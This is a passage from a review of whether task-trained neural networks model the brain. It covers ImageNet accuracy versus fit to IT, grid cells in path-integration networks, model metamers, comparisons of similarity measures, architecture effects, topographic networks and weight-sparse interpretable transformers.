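The 2014 correlation suggested that computer vision would improve models of the brain as a by-product, and for several years it did. But *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from IT in two monkeys and found that the most accurate networks predicted the neurons less well. One network with 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the recordings as well as another with 84.9%. Training without labels or against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, made no difference. Each monkey saw only 14 images, although the recordings included responses to many parts of each one. This result would be weak by itself, but the paper reports the same trade-off in three other IT datasets.

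Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the networks explain roughly half the variance in IT. EVA-02, a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy, matched IT no better than a small 2019 network designed for mobile phones. Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks succeed by using cues that primates ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. To test this, they asked people to mark the parts of a picture that identify the object, then compared the marks with the parts that influenced each network's decision. Agreement rose with the networks' accuracy up to a point and then fell steeply.

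In the 2023 study, the researchers also trained six networks to name the object in an image while relying on the parts of the image that people use. This improved the networks' fit to IT in both monkeys, so their architecture was evidently not what had limited it. But these networks learned partly from human behaviour, so their resemblance to a primate brain is no longer a product of the task alone.

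Comparing published networks has a drawback, which is that they differ in architecture, training data and much else. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training over 600 networks themselves under controlled conditions. They scored each network against recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and against primates' patterns of errors when naming objects. With C as the number of arithmetic operations used in training, divided by 10¹³, the scores follow the curves

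neural score ≈ 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

behavioural score ≈ 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06).

A perfect match would score 1. Increasing training from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations raises the neural score from about 0.35 to 0.42, and another hundredfold increase adds only 0.03. Over the same increases, the behavioural score rises from 0.19 to 0.39 and then to 0.54. More training would eventually make the networks' errors much like a primate's, if the curve holds that far, but the neural score would level off below 0.5. The architectures needed different amounts of training, but all approached roughly the same ceiling.

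Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline, possibly because of differences in training data. Many of the published networks that Linsley and colleagues examined were trained on enormous collections of internet images, while Gokce and Schrimpf mostly used ImageNet and a similar collection of everyday objects. In both studies, the early correlation does not extend to the most accurate networks. *Contravariance Theory*, from August 2026, still describes better task performance as bringing a better match to neural data, without mentioning that limit.

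This decline does not clearly contradict the contravariance principle. One might expect the most accurate networks to be the most brain-like, since by Cao and Yamins's definition reaching 85% accuracy is a harder task than reaching 70% on the same images. However, the principle assumes an architecture of fixed size, and the published networks grew. It also applies only to systems that solve the task, so it gives no reason to expect the best networks to resemble the brain of a monkey or a person who cannot match their accuracy. The decline does count against the practical advice to look for better brain models by making a labelling task ever more demanding.

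Some defenders of goal-driven modelling have changed the task instead. *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective* (Tang et al., 2025) compares families of networks with hours of human brain recordings and behaviour. It identifies two abilities that account for the organisation of visual cortex: recognising objects, and recognising motion regardless of what is moving. Networks trained on the single objective of modelling how the world changes over time developed both. Such networks are still far from reproducing the whole visual system. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports raw correlations of 0.10 to 0.43 between a large network trained on video and 19 visual regions.

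### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex. As an animal explores an open space, each one becomes active at many places, which together form a lattice of equilateral triangles. A common proposal is that grid cells help with path integration, which is tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. If any network that learned path integration developed grid cells, the task would explain why the brain has them.

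*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) appeared to show that a network trained only on a task can come to resemble the brain. A recurrent network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat and learned to produce the activity of simulated head-direction cells and place cells, each of which is active at one location. In one layer, 129 of the 512 units (25%) developed activity like that of the brain's grid cells. This depended on dropout, which silences randomly chosen units at each training step.

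Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells through the lens of pattern formation*, worked out why this could happen. Training first picks up the strongest regularities in the activity that the network has to produce. Suppose each simulated place cell has a central bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition. Breaking that shape into waves across the floor, one finds that waves of one particular length are the strongest. A further requirement that activity cannot be negative favours combinations of three such waves, at 60 degrees to one another:

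g(x) = cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x), with k₁ + k₂ + k₃ = 0.

Here x is a position on the floor, and each k gives the direction and frequency of one wave. The peaks of this sum form a triangular lattice.

The width of the place cells fixes the spacing of that lattice. If the central bump has width σ and the inhibition has twice its variance and equal total strength, the strongest wavelength is 2πσ/√(2 ln 2), or about 5.3σ, and neighbouring peaks are about 6.2σ apart. A σ of 12 centimetres gives a grid spacing of about 74 centimetres. Without the surrounding inhibition, the strongest component is uniform across space, so the argument for a lattice fails.

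Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) based an objection on this dependence in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the settings and the form of the output. Nearly all of the networks learned to track position, but only about 10% had even one grid-like unit. Grids did not appear when the networks were trained to output coordinates directly, or when the place cells lacked the inhibitory surround. They also disappeared when the regions where place cells were active varied in size, or when each cell had several such regions, as happens in real place cells. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the grids came from the researchers' choices rather than from path integration.

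Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* that their theory had already correctly predicted when grids emerge robustly and when they do not appear. On this view the 10% figure is not very informative, because it depends on how many of the 11,000 networks had settings that the theory had ruled out. That is a fair point about the percentage, but it requires conceding that path integration alone does not produce grids, when a reader of the earlier work might well have believed it does. Schaeffer and colleagues responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), restating that objection and arguing that the theory was only a rough guide even to the trained networks.

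In *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues dropped the simulated place cells used in earlier models. They instead required the network to give different places different codes, to give each place the same code whatever route led there, and to use its coding capacity economically. Grid cells appeared in several groups with different spacings, as they do in rodents. This makes a stronger case for explanation by constraints than the earlier models did, because nobody specified the shape of any cell's activity. However, the researchers derived these requirements from the known mathematical advantages of the grid code, so it is still unclear whether evolution imposed the same ones.

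### Do the networks see as people do?

A unit in a network can accurately predict a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs even when the two respond to different things. Suppose the neuron responds to an object's shape and the unit responds to its texture. In photographs, things with the shape of a cat nearly always have fur, so the unit will predict the neuron well on any number of new photographs. Tuckute and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate fit shows only that the network's features correlate with the brain's across the stimuli in the experiment.

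Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that this happens in practice. Psychologists learn how people see by changing one factor at a time, and Bowers and colleagues contend that the networks with the best brain scores do badly on such experiments. One of their examples comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019), which used pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard image network. Bowers and colleagues also cite networks' trouble with the relations between an object's parts, and with several illusions and grouping effects that people reliably experience.

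Their paper drew many published replies. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) defend the use of shared benchmarks for models that take real images as input, and want psychological experiments added to them. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language for expressing computational hypotheses about biological vision* that a failure refutes one network, and researchers can build another. Geirhos and colleagues had already done this by training the same architecture on pictures with scrambled textures, after which it chose the shape 81% of the time.

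These are good reasons to keep using networks, but they do not fully answer Bowers. The claim at issue is that learning to label photographs leads a network to see as primates do. The texture experiment shows that it need not, since a network can do fairly well on ImageNet using texture alone. The repair works by preventing the network from relying on texture. This supports the idea that constraints shape solutions, but it also shows that the original task constrained the network less than its 1,000 categories suggest.

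Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, found a way to look for such differences without guessing them in advance. A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response. They took a natural image x and recorded its activity f(x) at one layer of a network. Then they started from random noise and adjusted its pixels to produce an image x′ that made

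‖f(x′) − f(x)‖² / ‖f(x)‖²

as small as possible. They kept the result only if the network also gave both images the same label. A network that ignored only what people ignore would yield metamers that people could recognise.

People could usually recognise the metamers from early layers. Most of those from late layers looked like noise or meaningless patterns, and the same was true of sounds from networks trained on speech. Training without labels did not remove the problem, but adversarial training reduced it. The usual brain-fit scores did not indicate which networks would have recognisable metamers, so two networks can predict neural responses about equally well and still differ greatly in how recognisable their metamers are.

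Other networks mostly failed to recognise the metamers too, and the ones they recognised best were also the ones that people recognised best. If the task had determined what a network ignores, networks trained on it should have recognised one another's metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances beyond those the task requires.

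## How can one tell whether two networks have found the same solution?

To tell whether two networks have found the same solution, one must first decide which differences between them matter. Two separately trained networks almost never have the same weights or the same activity. Some differences are trivial, such as the order in which a program lists the units. Others are harder to judge, such as when one network has a separate unit for each feature of an object and another mixes the same features across its units. Every measure of similarity ignores some differences and counts others, so, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) points out, choosing a measure means committing to what one cares about in the two systems. The contravariance principle makes no definite prediction until someone makes that choice.

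Most measures compare the activity of one layer from each network on the same inputs. Each layer's activity forms a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit. The measures differ in how much one table can be altered before it is compared with the other.

### Three layers with the same information

Suppose a layer has to signal whether an object is round (x = 1 or 0) and whether it is red (y = 1 or 0). Four images cover all the combinations. Three networks do this differently:

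- Network A has two units, with activity x and y.
- Network B has eleven units, ten of them copies of x and one with activity y.
- Network C has two units, with activity x + y and x − y before the activation function.

The next layer can get the same signal from all three. It can read off "round" by giving a weight of 1 to A's first unit, 1/10 to each of B's ten copies, or ½ to each of C's units.

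Linear regression, the weighted-sum fitting used in goal-driven modelling, gives all three networks a perfect match, because each unit in any of them is a weighted sum of the units in any other. This relation is called weak alignment. Regression ignores copying, stretching and mixing, and shows only whether a weighted sum can extract the same information. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that when each model can be adjusted to fit the data, as in regression, the best-fitting model may not be the right one, even if the test uses new data.

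Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitting. For each network, it calculates the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, then correlates the two lists of distances. In network A, two images that differ only in shape or only in colour are 1 apart, and two that differ in both are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. In network B, a difference in colour still adds 1 to the squared distance, but a difference in shape adds 10, so images that differ only in shape are √10 ≈ 3.16 apart and those that differ in both are √11 ≈ 3.32 apart. The correlation between the two lists is only 0.55. In network C, every distance is √2 times as long as in A, so the correlation with A is 1. Rotation, reflection and overall scaling don't affect the result of RSA, but stretching one feature relative to another does.

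Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works on similarities instead of distances. After subtracting each unit's average, it multiplies the two patterns for each pair of inputs unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives a table K for each network, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. Treating x and y as columns of four centred values,

K_A = xxᵀ + yyᵀ and K_B = 10xxᵀ + yyᵀ,

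and the score is 11/√(2 × 101) ≈ 0.77. CKA ignores the same differences as RSA, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* notes that the two are closely related even though researchers routinely treat them as separate. With few inputs and many units, as in most brain recordings, the standard version of CKA has a further problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* reports that it can then give high scores even to pairs of random tables.

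Procrustes analysis, a compromise between regression and unit matching, rotates or reflects one network's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible.

The strictest measures pair up individual units. *Convergent Learning* (2015) tried to reorder the units of one network so that each lined up with a similar unit in another. This is awkward when the networks differ in size, so *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) lets a unit divide its match among several others. If A has two units and B has eleven, each unit in A has half of the total weight, and each unit in B can receive one eleventh. All the weight of A's "round" unit can be matched perfectly, but only one eleventh of the total can go from A's "red" unit to the one "red" unit in B. The rest of the "red" unit's weight goes to units with which it has no correlation, so the average correlation is ½ + 1/11 ≈ 0.59.

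| Measure | What it ignores | A and B (ten copies) | A and C (mixed units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Copying, stretching and mixing of units | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.89 | 1 |
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.77 | 1 |
| RSA (straight-line distance) | Rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.55 | 1 |
| Soft matching | Order of units, scale of each unit | 0.59 | 0.71 |

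Networks A and C are weakly but not strongly aligned, because no unit in C matches a unit in A. Networks A and B are strongly aligned under the definition in *Contravariance Theory*, which counts identical units only once. So a low soft-matching score doesn't always mean that the units respond to different things.

Two networks can also get a high score while carrying different information. Suppose each has ten units that signal "round", plus an eleventh that signals "red" in one network and "striped" in the other. On a balanced set of images, their CKA is 100/101 ≈ 0.99, much higher than for A and B. *Representation Biases* warns that real networks may likewise look alike because the easiest features dominate their activity, whether or not those features matter most to the computation.

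### Networks that run over time

Recurrent networks can also be compared by how their activity at one moment leads to their activity at the next. Suppose two recurrent networks follow the same average path during a task. If a random disturbance pushes them off the path, the error halves at each step in the first network but persists in the second. RSA on their average activity would give them a perfect score, even though only the first network corrects the error.

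Dynamical similarity analysis is designed to detect this. It takes each network's activity over a short stretch of time and fits a linear rule, a matrix M, that predicts the next state from the recent ones. It then compares the two rules by finding the smallest value of

‖M₁ − C M₂ C⁻¹‖,

where C can be any rotation or reflection. In the example, the rule for errors is to multiply by 0.5 in one network and by 1 in the other, so the difference shows up. The measure ignores what the activity stands for. Two networks that store a colour and a direction in the same kind of circular memory could get a perfect match. It can also confuse a network's own dynamics with changes that its inputs impose.

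### How closely do trained networks match?

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared dozens of vision networks, layer by layer, using regression, Procrustes and unit matching. Regression gave the highest scores, but Procrustes came close, so networks with the same design but different random starting weights differ mostly by a rotation, with little of the stretching that regression allows. Unit matching scored lower, though well above chance. We wouldn't expect single units to match this well if training mixed features across units at random, as in networks A and C.

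Brains may share this property. According to *Contravariance Theory*, Khosla and colleagues showed in 2024 that brains and networks can agree in the tuning of single units or voxels (what each responds to and how strongly), as well as in the information a whole layer carries. Such shared directions are called "privileged axes". They are a reason not to rely on regression alone to measure similarity, because regression would give the same score if the axes were scrambled.

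The match was closest in early layers and weakened with depth, but a layer's best match in another network was usually the layer at the corresponding depth, even when the architectures differed. Kapoor and colleagues also used 17 sets of altered images to test networks trained on ImageNet. The early layers stayed as similar as before, while the later layers diverged more the further the images departed from the training set. Whether two networks appear to have found the same solution can therefore depend on the images used to compare them.

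Nearly all of the similarity appeared during the first pass through the training images, long before the networks were good at the task. Kapoor and colleagues see this as a problem for the contravariance principle, according to which similarity comes from the demands of performing well. They suggest that the images, the architecture and the early course of training matter more. The timing shows that networks can become alike without having solved the task, but the task may still matter, because the error on it drives the first pass as much as the later ones. Comparing the networks with others trained on a different task, or on random labels, would test the task's role more directly.

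### What the task leaves open

Network B computes exactly what network A does, so no requirement on behaviour could rule out B's extra copies. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) examined a broad class of weight changes that leave the output of a network with one hidden layer the same for every possible input. These changes affect the hidden layer's activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. An added feature leaves the output unchanged if its outgoing weights are zero, or if several added units cancel one another out.

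For a network with rectified units, the table of similarities between inputs then splits into two parts:

K = Σ γᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ + Σ δⱼ uⱼuⱼᵀ.

Each f lists the values, across the inputs, of a feature that the function needs. Each u does the same for an extra feature, and the γs and δs are positive weights. Theiss and colleagues call the first part essential and the second auxiliary. The function determines which essential features must be present in some form, but not the weights, so someone could make the auxiliary part large enough that it dominates the essential part.

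A wider network has room for more extra features and copies, so its possible RSA scores cover a wider range. When the inputs have many dimensions, as photographs do, a wide enough network can come arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1 or −1 with any reference, including a brain recording, without changing what it computes. For 100 images, 4,949 units beyond the minimum are enough.

Someone could construct these networks, but the theorem does not imply that training produces them. A preference for small weights would remove much of the freedom. Suppose each "round" copy in network B has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1/10. Across the ten copies, the squares of these weights add up to 10 × (1 + 1/100) = 10.1. If both weights are 1/√10 instead, the network computes the same function and the total falls to 2, matching A's single unit with two weights of 1. Each copy's activity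 also shrinks to x/√10, so the ten copies together contribute as much to the distances as A's one unit, and the RSA score rises from 0.55 to 1.

Theiss and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, all the networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible weights have the same geometry, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. They conclude that the contravariance principle need not hold for networks with spare units unless something besides the task restricts how they compute their answers. This seriously limits what a task can explain by itself, at least for measures that depend on geometry. Copying and rescaling units would not affect a regression score.

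### Does anything decide between the measures?

A finding that one network is more brain-like than another may depend on the measure used. *Only Brains Align with Brains* cites two 2024 studies, by Soni and colleagues and by Ahlert and colleagues, in which different measures gave inconsistent rankings of the same models.

Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, turns this into an objection to Cao and Yamins, who hold that image networks already resemble the visual system closely enough to count as mechanistic explanations of it. RSA supplies much of the evidence for such claims, but it requires a choice of distance. Correlation distance treats the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) as identical, because activity rises across the units in the same proportions, while straight-line distance puts them 3.7 apart. Grujičić argues that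 each choice picks out a different type of mechanism as the one the network and the brain share. The method doesn't show which type is relevant to recognising objects, so a high score leaves open which mechanism the brain uses.

One could choose a similarity measure by how well it tracks behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) uses the criterion that differences in behaviour should correspond to differences in internal similarity, and finds that Procrustes and linear CKA meet it best. This criterion addresses relevance directly, but networks can behave alike for different internal reasons, as A and C show.

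The best reply comes from *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025), which does not mention Grujičić. It proposes comparing a model with a brain by the same standard as two animals' brains. Two mice don't have matching sets of neurons, but both have a mouse's visual system, so the right measure should ignore only the differences found between normal mice. The researchers therefore look for the strictest set of transformations that still predicts one animal's activity from another's as accurately as possible. Using these transformations, it should be possible to predict an animal's activity from a good model's, and the model's from the animal's, as well as between two animals.

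Thobani and colleagues first tried this on copies of one image network trained from different random starts. Regression matched the copies closely before each activation function, only moderately well after it, and closely again at the next layer's weighted sums. They call this pattern "zippering", and networks A and C show how it can happen. For an object that is red but not round, C's second unit has the value −1, which a rectifier turns into 0. A's units are never negative, so the rectifier leaves them unchanged. The best weighted sum of A's units now explains only two thirds of the variance in C's second unit. But if the next layer computes x + y, A can add its two units and C can use its first, so the networks match again.

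The divergence therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the networks found different solutions. The researchers could predict one copy from another much better than with regression alone when they undid the activation function, applied a linear map and then reapplied the activation function. A seven-layer network trained on a million examples of the same mapping did little better than this method.

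Soft matching, the strictest measure, did worse than regression at separating layers. A measure has to give high scores to the same layer in different copies of a network as well as low scores to different layers, and soft matching often failed to recognise the same layer. It also did worse than regression on recordings from 31 mice and on brain scans of people. The method that allowed for the activation function predicted best in mice, but in people ordinary regression did just as well, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the effect.

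Mapping in both directions also exposes the extra features that Theiss and colleagues describe. A model with many irrelevant units may still predict brain responses well, but brain responses will not predict those units. In the human data, regression from model to brain barely distinguished between several networks. Regression from brain to model gave higher scores to networks trained partly to make neighbouring units respond alike, as neighbouring neurons in visual cortex often do. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that recordings missing many neurons could distort this reverse test.

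This gives researchers a reason to prefer one measure over another, which Grujičić says they lack. But it only partly answers the question of relevance, because all mice share some features that have nothing to do with recognising objects, and a model could fail the test for lacking them. The standard may also change with the species, the recording method and the few transformations researchers have tried.

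*Contravariance Theory* suggests that the choice of measure matters less for hard tasks, because under its assumptions weak alignment in adjacent layers forces strong alignment. Even if so, only regression and unit matching would be reconciled. RSA could still disagree with them, because strong alignment between rectified networks allows each unit its own scale. For example, multiplying the activity of A's "round" unit by √10 and dividing its outgoing weight by √10 gives a network that computes the same function and is strongly aligned with the original, but the RSA score between the two is again 0.55.

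## How much does the architecture determine?

A vision network's architecture accounts for much of its match to early visual cortex and less of its match to the areas that recognise objects. The architecture usually allows more than one way to do a task. Researchers separate the effects of architecture and task by holding one fixed and varying the other. They compare untrained networks with brains, or train networks with different architectures on the same photographs. They also add restrictions to an architecture, some copied from biology and some meant to make the trained network interpretable.

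### What convolution rules out

If a layer has 16 units in a 4 × 4 grid and every unit receives every pixel of a 6 × 6 image, the layer has 16 × 36 = 576 weights. If each unit receives only a 3 × 3 patch, shifted by one pixel from its neighbour's patch, the number drops to 16 × 9 = 144. In a convolutional layer, all 16 units also share the same nine weights, called a filter, so only nine remain. The computer slides the filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies the nine pixels by the nine weights and adds up the products.

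Now suppose the task fixes the sum that each of the 16 units must produce for one image. That gives 16 equations. With 576 weights, there are still 560 independent ways to change the layer while keeping those sums the same, and with 144 weights there are 128. With nine shared weights, there are more equations than unknowns, so usually at most one filter works, and possibly none does. For example, a single filter cannot detect vertical edges in one corner of the image and horizontal edges in another, so real convolutional layers have many filters and apply each of them everywhere.

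Weight sharing also determines how the network responds at positions where it has seen no examples. A filter that detects an edge on the left will detect the same edge on the right, whereas a fully connected layer has to learn the two cases separately. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) notes that convolutional networks can generalise much better than fully connected ones with far fewer parameters. But it warns against using parameter count to predict generalisation, since wider networks can do better than narrower ones.

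Brains do not literally share weights, and xcorr's *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) calls weight sharing a crude approximation of them. The fly's visual system comes much closer to sharing weights. According to *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, the columns of its optic lobe form a regular hexagonal lattice, and the cells of each type act like one filter applied across the image. Flies that grow up in darkness show only subtle changes in visual behaviour, so this wiring seems to need little visual experience.

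### Networks before training

Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2025) tested how closely networks with no visual experience can match brain activity. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of wide networks with random weights against brain recordings from monkeys and people. Some convolutional networks matched the recordings almost as well as a classic trained network. These networks reduced spatial detail from layer to layer while increasing the number of filters. Adding units to other kinds of network helped much less. The match was closer for the monkey recordings than for high-level areas of the human brain.

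Nobody trained these networks' filters, but regression did fit a weighted sum of their units to the brain data, and a wide network gives regression thousands of features to combine. The result shows that random convolutional features contain much of the information needed to predict the brain data, but it doesn't show that individual random units behave like neurons. Width cannot be the whole explanation, because increasing it did little to improve the match for the other architectures. Wang and Ponce (2025) say in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* that structure alone can help explain the match, which seems about right.

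Farahat (2025) found that sufficiently complex convolutional networks with random weights predict early visual cortex well, but not late visual cortex. Training may even worsen the match to V1. In *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), one pass through the training images reduced networks' similarity to human V1 by 25 to 90%, depending on the learning rule, while similarity to an object-selective area tended to rise slightly. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network with 10% accuracy matched V1 better than a trained one with 75% accuracy. However, the untrained network's correlation with V1 was only 0.053, and some of its layers that rescale activity had no effect, so the two networks were not fully comparable.

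Both of these studies used RSA, which involves no fitting. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) instead scored how well networks predicted neural responses in three areas, and networks with random weights predicted worst. With the same architecture and training data, training each layer on its own objective gave better predictions in all three areas than ordinary supervised training. Whether training improves the match to early vision therefore seems to depend on both the measure and the training objective.

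Random networks can match the brain even better if their architectures are chosen for that purpose. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that, with random weights, matched the brain better than trained classifiers did. But the search used brain recordings to select the architectures, so the recordings influenced these networks even though their weights were untrained.

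### Different networks, similar fits

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, varied the architecture while keeping the task nearly the same. They compared nine convolutional networks, with 8 to 201 layers and 1.24 million to 138 million parameters, with fMRI scans of 24 people who looked at 62 images. They tested each network before and after training on ImageNet, both with and without fitting. Fitting meant adjusting how much each layer's main features counted, and they evaluated every fit on new images and new people.

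On average, the networks explained these shares of the explainable variation in IT:

| | Without fitting | With fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12% | 21% |
| Trained | 19% | 48% |

Training and fitting together improved the match to IT far more than either did alone. After both, the networks differed in their match to IT by no more than people's brains differ from one another, and deeper networks did no better than shallower ones. The large effect of fitting suggests that the task leads a network to learn the right features but does not fix their proportions. This agrees with the theorem of Theiss and colleagues.

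Storrs and colleagues attribute the similar results to what the nine networks share, a deep series of filters that each cover a small part of the image. They tested no network without such filters, so they cannot tell how one would do. Gokce and Schrimpf included other kinds of network and found that convolutional ones matched the brain better even before training. With enough training, all the architectures approached roughly the same ceiling, so convolution seems to help early on without being necessary.

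The value of training is less certain without fitting. *Can visual object representations in the human brain be modelled*, a 2020 paper by Truzzi and Cusack, found that one untrained network matched human IT better than its trained versions did. *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition characterize the mouse visual system?* reports that random weights predicted mouse visual cortex as well as trained ones, which may be because object recognition is the wrong task for mice.

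### Is it only dimensionality?

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, argue that neither task nor architecture is the main reason some networks predict the brain well. They point instead to the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies across images. To measure this, they find the layer's principal components, the independent directions of greatest variation, and calculate the effective dimensionality

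ED = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. Three directions with equal variance give an ED of 3. If the variances are 8, 1 and 1, the ED is only 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates.

Across 568 layers, mostly from two versions of one convolutional design, layers with higher ED tended to predict monkey IT better. The trend held among layers at the same depth. It also held separately among untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. It did not appear in monkey V1.

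A layer with many strong dimensions is more likely to include those that the brain uses. Regression can ignore the rest, but it cannot add dimensions that the layer lacks. As Elmoznino and Bonner acknowledge, this would be true even if the brain used only a few dimensions, so the dimensionality of visual cortex cannot be inferred from their result. However, they found the same trend with RSA, which cannot discard dimensions in this way.

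Conwell and colleagues found no such trend across a more varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that ED is not comparable across very different architectures, because components such as normalisation layers change it regardless of what a network has learned. They also object that Conwell and colleagues mixed the variety of features with variation across image positions. This defence is reasonable, but it narrows the theory, because a quantity that is comparable only within one type of architecture cannot explain why different architectures fit the brain about equally well.

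According to the more general account in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023), how well regression predicts neurons depends on both how a layer's variance is spread across its dimensions and whether those dimensions line up with the neurons' responses. If one layer encodes shape and colour equally strongly, and another encodes shape and position equally strongly, both have an ED of 2, but only the first can predict a neuron that responds to colour. ED therefore cannot replace an account of which features a network has and why. Training may improve the fit partly by raising ED, since trained networks had a higher ED than untrained ones, and networks trained on varied photographs tended to have a higher ED than those trained only on indoor scenes.

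### Adding a cost from biology

Neurons have positions in the brain, and long connections between them use space and energy. Neighbouring cells in V1 tend to prefer similar orientations, and cells that respond to faces form patches further along the visual pathway. A standard convolutional network cannot reproduce these arrangements, because it does not assign relative positions to the units for different features.

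The topographic deep artificial neural network (TDANN), published in 2024, gives each unit a position on a simulated sheet of cortex. Training minimises

L = L_task + α L_spatial,

where the second term is small if nearby units respond more alike than distant ones, and α sets its weight. After training on photographs without labels, an early layer had a map of orientations like that of V1, and a later layer had patches of units that preferred faces, bodies or places.

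The spatial term was bound to produce some kind of clustering, since it rewards neighbours that respond alike. But it does not specify orientations or faces, so the particular maps are a real result. The layout also helped to keep connections between areas short, although the term does not penalise wiring length. The spatial term changed the features as well as their positions. The TDANN's representations had fewer dimensions than those of networks without the term, yet they were more brain-like, the reverse of the trend that Elmoznino and Bonner found.

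Some features of these maps do not require a spatial penalty during training. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* takes a network that can already categorise objects and arranges its features smoothly on a grid. The resulting map had large divisions between animate and inanimate things and between big and small objects, along with clusters for faces and scenes. However, it had no distinct region for bodies, so this method is not enough to reproduce the whole map.

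### Constraints that make a network readable

Researchers can also constrain a network to make it easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to continue Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit had only a few connections.

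The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform to a set standard with the rest of the model fixed at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string of text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer computes one signal that marks any opening quotation mark and another that gives its type. A later attention head, which copies information from earlier positions, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to produce the matching closing mark.

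Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give 0.02. Gao and colleagues reasoned that the model should therefore make mistakes on very long nested lists, and it did. This meets Cao and Yamins's test of intelligibility, because the researchers could predict the effect of a change before running the model.

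Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed size, sparser models are worse at predicting code. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult.

Most individual weights also remain unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off one weight at a time, had a language model describe the text on which this made a difference, and tested each description on new text. They found reliable descriptions for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in one of the OpenAI models. In two models with the same architecture, the rates were 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one.

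A network with readable weights won't necessarily learn the solution a person would choose. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) trained a small convolutional network to detect students who game a maths program, for instance by guessing repeatedly. They pushed every filter weight towards 0 or 1, so that each filter became a checklist of features over three successive actions. In the final network, the filters were the only learned parameters.

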